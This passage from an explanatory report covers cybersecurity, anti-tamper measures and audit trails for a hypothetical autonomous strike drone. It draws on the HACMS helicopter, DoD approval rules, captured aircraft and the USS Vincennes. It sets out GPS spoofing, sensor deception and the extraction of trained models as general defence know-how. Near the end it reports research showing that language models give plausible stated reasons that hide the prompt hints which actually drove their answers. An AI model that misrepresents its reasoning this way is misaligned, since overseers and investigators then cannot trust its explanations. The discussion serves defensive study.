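The aircraft must verify that a command came from its own operator. On an authenticated link, the ground station and the aircraft share a secret key. The ground station computes a code from the key, the message and a counter, and sends the code and counter with the message. The aircraft repeats the calculation and executes the command only if the codes match and the counter is higher than the last one it accepted. With a 128-bit code, a random guess succeeds about once in 3 × 10³⁸ attempts. The counter prevents replay, in which an adversary records a genuine command to fire and retransmits it later, when a different vehicle may be at the target location.

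Authentication does not prevent jamming, so the aircraft's behaviour without a link matters. It also fails if an intruder is inside the ground station, because the malicious commands will then carry valid codes. Protection against such commands has to be on board the aircraft, which could, for example, reject any order to leave its approved area, no matter who appears to have sent it.

Satellite navigation signals are faint by the time they reach the ground, so a nearby transmitter can drown them out or imitate them. Imitation, called spoofing, is worse for an autonomous aircraft because the aircraft may not detect it. The usual cross-check uses inertial sensors, which estimate position without any outside signal by adding up the aircraft's accelerations and turns. If the satellite position jumps five kilometres in a minute and the inertial position does not, the software should treat the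 satellite position as suspect.

A spoofer can avoid detection by moving the false position slowly. If the inertial estimate drifts by half a metre a second, the software has to tolerate at least that much disagreement to avoid constant false alarms. A spoofer who stays within that rate could put the aircraft 900 metres off course in 30 minutes without triggering the check. The boundary monitor in the earlier calculation started its turn about 520 metres from the edge, assuming a position error of at most 30 metres. With an error of 900 metres, it would need to start nearly 1,400 metres away. A third source of position, such as matching camera images to a stored map, would reduce the error a spoofer could introduce undetected. The Board recommended that planners expect to change their sources of position during operations.

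Attacks on the sensors are the hardest to stop with conventional security. GovCIO describes evasion as altering an input after deployment to change the system's response. Against the example aircraft, this could mean paint, netting or a decoy. Encryption does not help because the false information arrives as ordinary light. Comparing a visible-light camera with a heat sensor makes deception harder, because a plywood tank must also reproduce the heat pattern of a real one. Transmitters that imitate enemy radars could deceive the second version of the aircraft in a similar way. If it relied on radio emissions alone, it would have no other sensor data to check them against.

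The Board also recommended that systems monitor themselves, compare their behaviour with a baseline, and alert the operator to signs of spoofing or intrusion. The baseline might record the normal processor load, the usual number of messages between components and how many vehicles the classifier flags in an hour. False alarms make this difficult. Suppose the monitor checks 50 such quantities once a minute over a six-hour flight, and each check has a one-in-100,000 chance of a false alarm. That is 18,000 checks and an average of 0.18 false alarms per flight. At 100 flights a year for each of 200 aircraft, the fleet would produce 3,600 false alarms a year, or about ten a day. Real attacks might be very rare, so operators would soon learn to dismiss the alerts.

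### Separating components: the HACMS helicopter

Some attacks will get through, so designers also try to confine an intruder to the first part of the system breached. The best public evidence that this can work on an aircraft comes from the High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems (HACMS) programme, run by the Pentagon research agency DARPA. Its main test aircraft was Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a helicopter that can fly itself.

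In 2013 a red team broke into a helicopter that, according to DARPA's *HACMS*, Boeing's engineers had initially been confident was immune to cyber-attack. *Formally Verified Software in the Real World* reports that the attackers could have crashed the helicopter or sent it anywhere they chose. One computer flew the aircraft, and another handled the mission, including the camera and the link to the ground. The mission computer ran one large application on Linux. An intruder who got into any part of it could reach the rest, and from there the flight computer.

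The HACMS team rebuilt the mission computer around seL4, a microkernel. A microkernel is the small core of an operating system that controls which memory each program can use and which other programs it can communicate with. seL4 has about 10,000 lines of code, and a computer-checked mathematical proof shows that the code behaves as specified. Further proofs show that, in a suitably configured system, no component can gain more authority than the security policy allows, or change or read data without permission. The proof about reading data does not cover what a program might infer from the timing of events.

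Boeing's engineers did most of the conversion. They first ran the old software unchanged in a virtual machine on seL4, which did not by itself make the system safer. They then split the software into parts connected by restricted channels. They rewrote the communication, cryptography and mission-management functions in a language that prevents certain kinds of programming error. They left the camera software on Linux and expected it to have flaws, but it could only pass data to the mission manager, which checked the data before using it.

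DARPA then gave the red team six weeks to attack the converted helicopter, and the team failed. In the next round the attackers had all the code and documentation and full control of the camera partition, as though they had already broken into the old software, but they could not get out of the partition. In February 2017 the red team attacked the helicopter in flight, with two test pilots aboard by DARPA's account, and the pilots noticed no difference in performance. The attacks included rogue camera software and a virus on a USB stick inserted during maintenance.

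This is unusually good evidence for a security measure because it compares the same type of aircraft before and after the change, against attackers who knew more than most real ones would. It also shows engineers can retrofit separation to an existing machine. Computerworld's *Secure UAVs step closer following NICTA tests* put the cost of the joint air-vehicle project at US$18 million over four and a half years, although much of that presumably paid for tools that others can now reuse. DARPA says no one has yet hacked the system, but how much that proves depends on how many capable people have tried.

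The technical account of a quadcopter with the same basic architecture as the example aircraft assumed sound cryptography and excluded basic jamming. The proofs covered the kernel and its configuration, but the argument that the whole aircraft was secure remained partly informal. The method suits properties that the structure of the software can enforce, such as "the camera cannot send commands to the flight computer". *UAV Resilience Against Stealthy Attacks* (2025) describes a kind of attack that threatens both the HACMS approach and runtime monitoring when designers use either alone.

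On the example aircraft, separation could stop an intruder in the camera software from steering the aircraft or firing the missile, but not from changing what the camera reports. The operator would see a false picture with a false label, and could select the wrong vehicle even though every component stayed within its permissions. On the Little Bird, the camera was not critical to flight, so containing the intruder solved most of the problem. On an aircraft built to find targets, the software that handles images needs nearly as much protection as the flight controls.

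### How a US programme obtains security approval

Pentagon Instruction 8500.01 sets the department's cybersecurity policy, and Instruction 8510.01 establishes the risk management framework, the procedure for approving a system. A programme starts by rating how much harm a loss of confidentiality, integrity or availability would do. For the example aircraft, integrity and availability would probably rate high. The ratings determine which controls apply from a standard catalogue, such as those for passwords, encryption and updates. Engineers put the controls in place, assessors test them, and an authorising official decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable. If it is, the official signs an authorisation to operate, and the programme continues to monitor the system.

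The Department of Defense's 2025 guide explains how to apply this to AI. It matches known attacks on AI systems with controls that reduce them, and lets a programme depart from the standard set if it documents the departure and tracks any unmitigated risk until it is resolved. The guide does not apply retroactively to systems in operation, though it encourages programmes to use it when they upgrade. It also sets no performance expectations for the AI, so an authorisation to operate is not evidence that the classifier can distinguish a bus from a truck.

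On 24 September 2025 the Department of War announced that the Cybersecurity Risk Management Construct would replace the framework. The department said the old procedure relied too much on static checklists and manual work, and failed to account for operational needs and cyber survivability. The construct has five phases: design, build, test, onboard and operations. Security work begins in design, automated monitoring starts when a system enters service, and dashboards then show the system's condition in real time. The construct's ten principles include automation, a focus on the most important controls, and reciprocity, which means one office reuses another's assessment instead of repeating it.

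The largest change for the example aircraft is the move from a "snapshot in time" to continuous assessment. If the software is updated five times between January and June, an official who approved it in January knows little about the version flying in June. But live monitoring suits servers better than aircraft that lose contact during missions, so the programme would have to examine some of the data after landing.

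Cyber survivability is the ability to complete a mission despite a cyber-attack. Its requirements cover preventing attacks, limiting their effects and recovering afterwards. For the example aircraft, a requirement might specify that if an intruder takes control of the camera computer, the aircraft must still be able to fly home, must not be able to fire, and must be ready to fly again within a day on software that engineers know to be sound. Assessors can use a checklist to confirm that the aircraft encrypts its link, but they can only test a requirement like this one with a realistic attack.

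The announcement states aims and principles more than detailed rules. In July 2026 the Department of War's online policy library still listed the older instructions, 8500.01 and 8510.01, so programmes presumably have to satisfy them while adopting the new approach. *Hemant Baidwan* (Edwards, 2026) reports that the White House also issued a memorandum, NSPM-12, in June 2026 that updated cybersecurity governance for national security systems.

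The September 2026 instruction allows software to be operated only if there is evidence about it, including a list of its components and a record of how it was built. Automated checks produce much of this evidence, but independent government teams must still test periodically for ways to break in.

It also covers code that AI tools write. Developers remain fully accountable for this code and must treat it as unverified input. The code must pass reviews and security tests like those for human-written code, and a person must approve any AI-generated change to a function that is critical for security or safety. Teams must record which models, versions and significant datasets they used to generate or test software. They may not enter non-public code into AI services that the department has not approved. Harper (2026), in *Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted software development*, read the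 accountability clause as suggesting that staff could face consequences if things go wrong.

Human approval is likely to be the bottleneck. Suppose an AI tool produces 10,000 lines of safety-critical changes for a monthly update. A careful reviewer who checks 200 lines an hour needs 50 hours to review them. If the tool becomes five times as productive, the review takes 250 hours, and the programme must hire more reviewers, accept fewer changes or let reviewers skim. The instruction requires the review but does not specify how much time a reviewer needs.

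The rules also exempt software funded under the budget categories for research and early prototypes until it moves into acquisition or operational use. An early prototype of the second version of the aircraft could therefore fly with software that had never had to meet them. Security can be added later, as the Little Bird shows, but a programme about to field a working prototype has strong reasons not to wait for that work.

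### What reviewers have found in US programmes

The US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, reviewed the Pentagon's own test results in *Weapon Systems Cybersecurity* (2018). Between 2012 and 2017, testers routinely found mission-threatening vulnerabilities in nearly all the weapon systems under development that they tested. In one case, a team of two gained access to a system in an hour and full control within a day. Another programme had fixed only one of the 20 vulnerabilities found in an earlier assessment. Some programme officials dismissed test results as unrealistic. The report does not name the systems, so it cannot be used to compare types of weapon, but many of the attacks were simple, which suggests that basic precautions were missing.

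In a 2021 follow-up, the same office found that three of the five contracts it examined had contained no cybersecurity requirements when the government awarded them. That helps to explain the earlier findings, since contractors have little reason to build protections that their contracts don't require. These reviews describe an earlier generation of programmes, but Bernstein (2026), in *Pentagon turns cybersecurity focus to weapons systems, operational technology*, reported in December that defence leaders were still working to secure legacy hardware.

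New software can have basic faults too. The US Army's Next Generation Command and Control system connects soldiers, sensors, vehicles and commanders. The operator of the example aircraft might depend on such a network for the positions of friendly troops, although the system is not itself a weapon. The defence company Anduril won a $100 million contract to build a prototype with Palantir, Microsoft and others, and said it had one working in a battlefield test eight weeks later, according to BNN Bloomberg (2025).

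On 5 September 2025 Gabriele Chiulli, the Army technology official responsible for authorising the prototype, signed a memo listing its critical security deficiencies. Stone, reporting for Reuters, quoted the memo's finding that the Army could not control who saw what, see what users were doing or verify that the software was secure. Chiulli concluded that the Army should treat the prototype as "very high risk" because an adversary was likely to gain lasting access undetected. Without activity records, the Army would also have struggled to find out whether anyone had exploited the other faults.

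The Army replied that it had mitigated the risks, Pomerleau reported in *Army says it's mitigated 'critical' cybersecurity deficiencies in early NGC2 prototype*. According to a summary by the news aggregator Particle, the Army's chief information officer, Leo Garciga, added that most of the fixes took days or weeks and that one application still needed work. Anduril called the memo an outdated snapshot, and Palantir said no vulnerabilities had been found in its platform, according to The Sunday Guardian.

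These replies and the memo could both be accurate. Faults present in September could have been fixed by October, and Palantir's platform could be sound while other companies' applications on the same network were not. The approval process worked in one respect, because an official with authority over the prototype identified the problems before the Army fielded it widely. But the prototype had reached users without basic access controls, and most of the evidence that this was fixed comes from the Army and the companies themselves. Breaking Defense (2026) reported that in June 2026 the Army chose Anduril, with Palantir, to lead the common data layer for the next phase. That decision shows that the Army was satisfied, but it is not an independent test.

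## Anti-tamper: protecting equipment that an adversary has captured

Encryption and signed updates protect the example aircraft from outsiders who can reach it only through its links and suppliers. If it comes down intact in enemy territory, the adversary can work on it in a laboratory for months. Its software, trained classifier, cryptographic keys and targeting rules are all on board, and there is no crew to destroy them.

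Besides practising how to deceive the classifier, the adversary could copy it for its own drones. It could also alter recovered aircraft and fly them back towards the owner's forces, who might mistake them for friendly aircraft. The main US policy, Department of Defense Directive 5200.47E, *Anti-Tamper (AT)* (2015), defines anti-tamper as engineering work to "prevent or delay" such exploitation. *Defense Acquisitions* (2004), a report by the US Government Accountability Office, explained that anti-tamper techniques will not stop a determined adversary but can slow or discourage one.

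### What captured aircraft have given away

On 1 April 2001 a US Navy EP-3, a crewed aircraft that collects radio and radar signals, collided with a Chinese fighter and made an emergency landing on Hainan island. The 24 people aboard tried to destroy its equipment and papers, using an axe and other tools. A later US inquiry found that they had not trained properly for this and had left much classified material intact. China kept the aircraft for three months and returned it in pieces. The case is a good argument for automatic protection, since even a crew with time to act did not destroy everything.

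In December 2011 Iran displayed a US RQ-170 stealth reconnaissance drone that looked largely undamaged. Iran said its forces had taken control of it electronically, while US officials blamed a malfunction. Iran later showed what it called copies, and in February 2018 Israel shot down an Iranian drone that Israeli officials linked to the RQ-170's design. Anti-tamper measures could not have stopped Iran from copying the aircraft's shape, because anyone who holds an airframe can measure it. Iranian officials also said they had decoded the aircraft's data, but the public evidence for that is much weaker than the evidence that they copied its shape.

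In a more recent case involving AI, Ukraine's military intelligence agency published details in June 2025 of the V2U, a Russian attack drone that the agency says can search for and select targets by itself. Investigators found a Chinese-made minicomputer built around an Nvidia Jetson Orin, a commercial module for running AI on small machines. The parts list alone was useful because it showed which exports Russia depended on. The published findings mostly concern hardware, so they do not show whether anyone extracted the drone's trained model.

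### How a US programme decides what to protect

Directive 5200.47E covers research projects, urgent purchases and exports as well as ordinary programmes, if the finished item contains critical program information. The US uses this term for the elements of a system whose loss would remove its military advantage. The Department of Defense's *Critical Program Information (CPI) Identification and Protection* (2015) gives software algorithms and specific hardware as examples. The Secretary of the Air Force runs the anti-tamper effort for the whole department, and each service has its own anti-tamper office.

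The programme's engineers start by dividing the system into the smallest parts they can. According to the Department of Defense's *DoD Technology and Program Protection Guidebook* (2022), they then look for parts that do something better than anything on the commercial market or in an adversary's inventory. The program manager approves the resulting list, as does the milestone decision authority, the official who decides whether the programme may move to its next stage.

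The guidebook excludes unmodified commercial technology, cryptographic solutions, waypoints, target locations, and the system's own weaknesses, among other things, from the list of critical program information. Much of what an adversary would find in the example aircraft is therefore not on the list, even if it is secret. Other rules, mainly those on classified information and communications security, have to protect the keys and the target list. The directive makes the National Security Agency responsible for confirming that cryptographic protection is as strong as the anti-tamper protection around it.

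It is unclear whether a trained classifier counts as critical program information (CPI). Woods (2023), the Pentagon's anti-tamper director, explained in *Critical Program Information (CPI) Identification Update* that custom software can be CPI but user and sensor data cannot. The classifier's learned settings are stored as data and derived from sensor data, yet they function as an algorithm. The sensible reading is that they count, because they provide the capability and another machine could run them. A programme that excluded them could leave its most valuable component off its CPI list.

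For each item on the list, the programme then weighs three things:

- Consequence: how much military advantage the United States would lose, and how much time and money it would need to regain it.
- Exposure: how likely an adversary is to obtain the item through battlefield loss or export.
- Threat: how interested and skilled foreign adversaries are, as assessed by the Defense Intelligence Agency.

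DAU's *Critical Program Information Risk Assessment*, training material from the Pentagon's acquisition university, tells programmes to assume the highest exposure by default, the level for exported equipment. That seems right for an aircraft that flies over enemy territory. With this default, consequence largely determines the result of the assessment, and Woods confirmed that the anti-tamper community uses consequence to set the level of protection. Programmes that contain the same technology have to agree on an equivalent level of risk, since an adversary will target the less protected copy.

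The programme records its choices in an anti-tamper plan, which includes the protection level, the chosen measures, how evaluators will test them and, where relevant, how the programme will manage the keys. The guidebook sets these deadlines for systems the United States buys for itself:

| Document | When it is due |
|---|---|
| Concept plan | 105 days before Milestone A, the decision to start maturing the technology |
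| Initial plan | 60 days before Milestone B, the decision to start full development |
| Final plan | 60 days before the critical design review, which settles the detailed design |
| Evaluation plan | 60 days after that review |
| Evaluation report | 60 days before Milestone C, the decision to start production |

The Air Force's anti-tamper office reviews these documents or delegates the job to the service concerned. The Secretary of the Air Force also advises the milestone decision authority in writing on whether the plan is adequate. The service that owns the system must arrange an evaluation independent of the programme. Experts examine the finished design and report the remaining risk, and the programme uses their report to decide whether to accept that risk. An official can therefore field a system with known weaknesses. Woods observed that cost, schedule and performance drive the milestone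 decision authority's choices, so protection competes with all three.

The anti-tamper plan is an appendix to the program protection plan, which needs its own approval. Under the Department of the Air Force's *Technology and Program Protection to Maintain Technological Advantage* (2022), the Under Secretary of Defense for Research and Engineering approves the latter plan for the largest programmes and leaves approval for most others to the services. The Air Force also requires program protection plans for demonstrations and prototypes, so an early prototype of the example aircraft's second version would need one, even though the Pentagon's 2026 software rules would exempt its code.

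The guidebook tells programmes to reassess their critical program information even after approval, whenever the threat changes, they plan an export, comparable technology becomes commercially available, or they update hardware or software. A full reassessment after every update would be impractical for an aircraft updated monthly. The programme would need a rule for which updates require one, and the rule should probably include classifier retraining.

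### The main protective measures

The Department of Defense's *What Is Anti Tamper* divides anti-tamper into deterring, impeding, detecting and responding to tampering. The details of real designs are secret, but the main types of measure are well known.

| Measure | How it works | What it achieves |
|---|---|---|
| Encrypted storage | Software and data stay scrambled until the aircraft needs them | Stored contents are unreadable without the key |
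| Hardware root of trust | A dedicated chip guards the keys and checks software before it runs | Keys stay out of ordinary memory, and altered software does not start |
| Tamper-sensing enclosure | Sensors around the electronics register attempts to open them | The system can react before an intruder reaches the contents |
| Key erasure | The device destroys its keys when it detects tampering | Encrypted contents become permanently unreadable |
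| Code obfuscation | A tool rewrites a program so that it works as before but is hard to follow | Analysts who obtain the code need longer to understand it |
| Functions kept off the vehicle | Sensitive software and data stay at the ground station | A captured aircraft does not contain them |

Most of these measures are of little use alone. Encryption, for example, lets designers guard a short key instead of a large amount of data, but it protects very little if the key is stored beside the data. Systems therefore need a hardware root of trust. *A Survey of Anti-Tamper Technologies* describes hardware that stores the keys for checking signatures and decrypts software just before it runs. The same chip can support the secure boot process that guards against malicious updates.

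Erasing an encryption key is much faster than overwriting the data it protects. In *Securing Autonomous Systems*, a 2006 paper for a British defence research conference, Hayat, Reeve and colleagues pointed out that wiping memory to military standards can take more time and power than a stricken vehicle has left. If the example aircraft stores 500 gigabytes and can overwrite 500 megabytes a second, a single pass would take about 17 minutes. Erasing a 256-bit key takes a fraction of a second and has the same effect, provided that the encryption is sound and no copy of the key survives. Hayat and colleagues also warned that the vehicle might be unable to erase even the key in an emergency. The sensors and the erasing circuit therefore need their own power supply, since a crash may well cut the main one.

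Automatic erasure can also be triggered by mistake. The fleet of 200 aircraft flies 20,000 missions a year. If the tamper sensors gave a false alarm on one mission in 10,000, two healthy aircraft a year would lose their software, possibly in the air. Designers can reduce that danger by letting the system erase its keys only under conditions that suggest a real loss, but a captured aircraft might not meet every condition they add. Erasure can also destroy the record that investigators need.

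Obfuscation is in principle the weakest protection, because the aircraft's processor must be able to run the code, so the aircraft holds everything an adversary needs to understand it. It still slows the adversary down, and it adds little or no weight. Keeping functions off the aircraft protects them much better, but an aircraft that must operate for 30 minutes without a link needs many of them on board. The example aircraft could leave its mission-planning software and the full target database on the ground and carry only what it needs for that day's area. An adversary who captured it would then learn less.

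### Trained models

A trained model is harder to protect than ordinary code, and obfuscation helps less, because an adversary can use the model without understanding it. Reverse engineers may need months to work out how a flight-control program behaves. But a classifier is mostly a large file of numbers in a fairly standard format, and whoever obtains the file can run it on another computer the same day.

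Capturing the model also makes it easier to fool. The adversary can test thousands of netting patterns against it overnight in a laboratory, instead of trying guesses in the field, where each trial risks a missile strike. Even if the adversary can't read the model, they can train an imitation by feeding it images and recording its outputs, as long as the captured computer will still run it. The programme therefore has to prevent unauthorised use as well as copying. One option is an authorisation that expires soon after the planned end of each mission, after which the root of trust will not decrypt the classifier. The time limit needs a margin for delayed flights, or the aircraft could lose its classifier while still searching for targets.

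Encrypting the stored model has almost no effect on speed. If the file is 200 megabytes and the aircraft can decrypt 400 megabytes a second, start-up takes half a second longer and the classifier then runs at full speed. But ordinary storage encryption does not protect the model while the classifier is running, because the processor has to be able to read the weights.

A trusted execution environment can. This is a part of a processor that the rest of the device's software cannot look into. On small devices it often has little memory and no access to the graphics processor or other accelerator that makes image recognition fast. Engineers can put only part of the model inside, and the time to process one image is then roughly

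T = T₀ × (1 − f + f × s)

where T₀ is the unprotected time, f is the fraction of the computation inside the protected area, and s is how many times slower that area is. Suppose the example aircraft normally needs 50 milliseconds an image and the protected area is ten times slower. Protecting a tenth of the computation raises the time to 95 milliseconds, even before counting the time to move data in and out. Protecting all of it raises the time to half a second, during which an aircraft flying at 50 metres a second covers 25 metres.

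Protecting only part of a model adds less overhead but is less secure than the protected fraction suggests. Engineers build many classifiers by adapting a public model, so an adversary who has the exposed part may be able to take the rest from the public version and retrain it. The best parts to protect are those that the programme's own training changed most. Some data-centre graphics processors can run inside a protected environment, which avoids most of the delay. A programme choosing a small, low-power board should check whether its accelerator can do the same before settling the design, because this is hard to add later in software.

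### Cost and late adoption

The Pentagon first told the services to use anti-tamper techniques in 1999. When GAO reviewed the policy five years later, it looked at 17 programmes, 12 of which reported having critical technologies, and studied six in depth. Managers disagreed widely about what was critical. One listed 400 technologies, and an intelligence agency cut the list to about 50. Another described a whole system as one critical technology, and the agency split it into about 15. In a third case, two services used the same technology but only one protected it at first, though the other eventually did too.

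Two programmes put the extra cost of anti-tamper protection at about 10 per cent, or $31 million for one and $56 million for the other. A third received contractor proposals totalling $35 million, rejected some of them and signed a $12.5 million contract change. Its officials said the work contributed to a six-month delay. Another expected to spend $87 million protecting two technologies, half of it on testing. These figures come from a few programmes more than 20 years ago, so they are a poor guide to current prices.

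The reasons for the delays are less outdated. Programmes that added protection late had to fit it around a finished design. On one programme, a protective coating made the system malfunction, which the team discovered just before production because it had not coordinated with the other engineers. On another, a national laboratory's fix for a similar problem melted key components. For the example aircraft, a sealed enclosure affects cooling, weight and access for repairs, which are easier to plan for at the start than to change once the airframe exists.

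GAO's *Defense Acquisitions* (2008) found that the department had produced training and a guidebook but still had no department-wide direction, and that managers lacked the tools to judge how much protection was enough. All the recommendations from 2004 remained open. Directive 5200.47E provided department-wide direction in 2015. A later GAO summary, archived in 2020, still called for some technology-protection programmes, including anti-tamper, to measure how effective and timely their processes were.

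Officials have described some of the same problems more recently. Woods (2022), in *Critical Program Information Identification*, reported industry's complaint that programmes often failed to identify critical program information accurately or consistently. A year later, he reported that more than 100 department and service policies used the term, with several different definitions. Reed (2023), a Pentagon official responsible for systems security, said the directive needed updating because it assigned duties to an office that the department had since split in two.

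Anti-tamper work continues at the Department of Defense, which has published new technical guidance, the AT Framework, and ran training on it in 2025. The department's *Announcing the 2026 DoD Anti-Tamper Conference* invited cleared specialists to a meeting in April 2026. Exports may put more pressure on this work. The Air Force has to confirm that a system meets its anti-tamper requirements before the system goes abroad. In 2026, after a presidential order meant to make arms sales easier, GAO reported that officials expected to finish reforms by November to the processes for releasing technology to foreign partners.

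An outsider cannot tell from any of this how long the protections last against a capable laboratory. GAO's 2008 review did not assess whether any programme had enough protection, and the evaluations that might answer the question are not public. Commanders and lawmakers with the right clearances can ask to see them, but everyone else has to rely on evidence that the process exists, which is a much weaker basis for judging the protections.

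### Should expendable drones carry protection?

Armed forces now buy some drones expecting to lose most of them. People often argue that these drones should carry little protection against tampering because they are cheap, their parts are often commercial, and their software will be out of date in months. Enclosures and special chips would also add weight, cost and delay to a product whose value depends on being light, cheap and available. Woods's 2022 presentation included a similar industry slogan, "unnecessary anti-tamper hurts the warfighter".

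US policy partly supports this. Unmodified commercial technology is not critical program information, so a drone built entirely from it needs no anti-tamper plan. The Defense Science Board noted in 2016 that commercial markets were already making autonomous capabilities available to both allies and adversaries. Guarding a processor achieves little if the adversary can buy the same one online. Ukraine learned something by recovering a V2U, for example, but its processor was already commercially available.

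The argument fails when the technology inside the drone is worth more than the drone itself. Suppose a $2,000 drone carries the same classifier as the example aircraft. An adversary who wants the classifier will collect the cheap drones, which fall in larger numbers and closer to its own troops, and the money spent on protecting the expensive aircraft is largely wasted. The requirement for consistent protection of shared technology is meant to prevent this.

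Cost also depends on the type of measure. The cost of designing the protection is shared across all units, so if it is $12.5 million, as on the programme GAO described, it adds $62,500 to each of 200 aircraft but only $125 to each of 100,000 drones. Protective hardware, however, must be bought for every unit. The contractor on that programme estimated a recurring price of $3,372 per unit, which would be minor on a large aircraft but would more than double the price of a $2,000 drone. For cheap drones, software measures therefore make more economic sense, such as encrypted storage, separate keys for each drone and short-lived authorisations, using security features already in the commercial processor.

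A better rule for expendable drones is to load only what the force can accept losing. They could carry a smaller classifier trained on public images, along with that day's keys and orders. This reduces performance somewhat, and commanders will sometimes want the best model on the cheapest drone. They should then assume the adversary will soon have the model, and decide whether a few weeks of advantage justify using it.

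### One capture and 200 aircraft

The example aircraft is too expensive to throw away but will still be lost from time to time. Suppose one mission in 2,000 ends with an aircraft down in enemy territory, and one in five of those leaves readable electronics. At 20,000 missions a year, the adversary recovers two usable aircraft annually, or ten in five years. If the protections defeat each attempt with a probability of 90 per cent, the chance that at least one attempt succeeds is

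1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 65 per cent

Raising the figure to 99 per cent reduces the chance to about 10 per cent. Both results assume that the attempts are independent, which understates the risk, because all the aircraft have the same protections and the adversary learns from each failure. The programme should therefore assume that someone will eventually extract the software, and ensure that the fleet can survive it.

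This is fairly easy for the keys. If each aircraft has its own keys, a capture exposes one link, and the ground station can stop accepting those keys as soon as the operator reports the loss. Mission orders lose much of their value within days. The classifier is harder to deal with because all 200 aircraft carry the same one. Monthly updates give limited protection, since a classifier retrained on mostly the same images will probably make many of the same errors, and camouflage that defeated the old one may well work on the new one.

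The programme could train a second classifier separately, on different images, and load it onto aircraft only after a capture makes it necessary. Testers would have to approve it in advance and keep it current, which nearly doubles that part of their work. The second version of the aircraft would also need to recognise enemy radars by their signals. The enemy could learn from a captured library of those signals which of its radars the United States had recorded, and an update could not undo that. The best protection is to load only the signals of radars expected in the area of each mission.

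## Audit trails: recording what the system sensed, decided and did

Suppose the example aircraft's missile destroys a bus. The classifier may have mistaken the bus for a truck, the operator may have selected the wrong vehicle, a spoofer may have shifted the aircraft's position, or an intruder may have altered the last update. Each cause needs a different remedy, but the wreckage may look the same in every case, so investigators need an audit trail to tell the causes apart.

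In 2016 the Defense Science Board demanded an "immutable, comprehensible record" of a machine's reasoning, but such a record is probably unattainable if the phrase is taken literally. Nobody can stop an adversary from damaging a log on a captured aircraft, so engineers try to make changes detectable. A record of reasoning is also hard to get from a classifier that does not reason in steps. The Board left open whether a "black box" audit trail would increase trust.

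### What the tapes showed about the USS Vincennes

On 3 July 1988 the US cruiser Vincennes, while fighting Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz, shot down Iran Air Flight 655 and killed all 290 people aboard. The crew had mistaken the climbing Airbus for an F-14 fighter descending towards the ship. The ship's Aegis combat system had recorded radar tracks and many of the operators' actions on magnetic tape. The US Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988) relied heavily on those tapes. A courier carried them to a Navy laboratory under a documented chain of custody, and analysts there worked from copies.

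The tapes contradicted the crew on the most important facts. One operator remembered the aircraft at 7,800 feet and descending at 445 knots when the ship engaged it, but the tapes show it at about 12,000 feet and climbing at 380 knots. Four crew members believed it was descending, and without the tapes the main evidence against their account would have been testimony from another ship, USS Sides. The tapes also recorded button presses, which show that one operator requested a fire-control radar more than 20 times while a colleague failed to complete the authorisation.

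The records had important gaps, however. Investigators could not recover what the captain and two senior officers had done at their display consoles. The inquiry's list of recorded voice circuits includes the external radio nets but not the internal ones the crew used to report to each other. The inquiry therefore had a second-by-second record of the computer's data, but had to rely on witnesses' memories for much of what people told the captain.

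Medical specialists suggested "scenario fulfilment", in which people convinced of an attack discard information that doesn't fit. The tapes also support a more mundane explanation. The ship's computer first labelled the airliner track 4474, then changed this to 4131, the number Sides was using. According to the Naval History and Heritage Command's *The Fog of War*, the captain asked about 4474 and was told it was descending at 450 knots. By then 4474 was the number of a US Navy jet, which was descending at that speed.

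The inquiry's timeline fits this account. It records a British warship transmitting track 4474 as a friendly aircraft more than 100 miles away, and a Vincennes operator selecting that track for five seconds. The track's speed was 448 knots, much closer to the speed the crew remembered than the airliner's 380. This doesn't prove the account, because only a recording of the internal circuits could establish what the captain asked and heard. But the tapes let later readers test an explanation that the inquiry's main findings did not adopt.

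### What to record

For the example aircraft, investigators would need at least the following:

| Item | Example entry | What it helps to establish |
|---|---|---|
| Software and model version | November release, with the classifier's hash | Whether a bad update was involved |
| Sensor inputs | The exact image the classifier received; satellite and inertial positions | Whether the picture was poor or the position false |
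| Candidate targets | Vehicle 7: truck 0.81, bus 0.14 | What alternatives the software considered |
| Rules in force | Approved area, permitted targets, time limit on a selection | Whether someone set the limits wrongly |
| Human commands | Operator selects vehicle 7 at 14:03:22 | Who authorised what |
| Operator's display | Image, label and warnings on the screen | What the operator could have known |
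| Link state | Signal lost at 14:03:40 | Whether anyone could have intervened |
| Action and outcome | Missile release, impact point, later damage report | What happened |

This list includes the display because of the USS Vincennes. The ship's computer held the aircraft's correct altitude, but the large screens in front of the captain could not show altitude in real time. A log of only the computer's data would omit what he saw and make his mistake harder to understand.

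The log must also show when a vehicle's identity is uncertain. If the example aircraft loses "vehicle 7" behind a building and picks up a different vehicle on the other side, the log must not show them as one continuous track. The tracking software should assign a new number and record the reasons the two might be the same vehicle. A confidence score of 0.81 should be read as an 81 per cent chance of being right only if testers have checked that the scores match actual error rates.

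*SecODD* (Kang, Yun and Choi, 2026) proposes a similar list for software that defends computer networks without waiting for a person. The list includes model and policy versions, confidence scores, candidate actions, executed commands and human overrides. The paper also proposes measuring evidence completeness, the fraction of required items available after an incident, with a default pass mark of 95 per cent. This is a useful check on a whole fleet but a poor one for a single incident, because a log with 19 of 20 required items would pass even if the missing item was the operator's command to fire. A programme would do better to make a few items compulsory and apply the percentage to the rest.

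### Why a record is not an explanation

The log entry "truck 0.81" records the classifier's output but not why it gave that score, which is what people usually want to know after a mistake. Under the Pentagon's "traceable" principle, relevant staff should be able to understand the technology. Some tools produce explanations, and one common kind draws a heat map over the image to mark the areas that supposedly influenced the result most.

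However, the explanation comes from a separate calculation, which may not match the classifier's own. Julius Adebayo and colleagues showed in 2018 that some popular heat-map methods produced much the same picture after the researchers randomised the network's learned settings. Such a map mostly picks out edges in the image, and would look sensible whatever the classifier had learned.

A related problem arises if a language model plans the aircraft's missions and writes out its reasons. Miles Turpin and colleagues found in 2023 that hints in a prompt could push models towards a wrong answer, and that the models then gave plausible reasons that rarely mentioned the hints. Training teaches a model to produce text that resembles good reasoning, but it does not guarantee that the text describes the computation that produced the answer. Investigators should log the stated reasons but treat them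 as output, not as evidence of what caused the system's action.

Replay is a better way to look for causes than relying on a stated reason, because another team can repeat the experiment. Investigators load the classifier version named in the log, give it the stored image and check that it produces the same score. They then change one thing at a time. If removing a strip of netting from the image switches the label from "truck" to "bus", the netting affected the label.

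Replay works only if the aircraft kept the exact image that the classifier received, because compressed video can produce a different score. An uncompressed image of 224 by 224 pixels in three colours takes only about 150 kilobytes, so storing one for each of 500 flagged vehicles would add 75 megabytes to a flight's log. Replay can show that netting changed the answer, but investigators need the training records to find out why the classifier learned to depend on netting.

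### Making changes detectable

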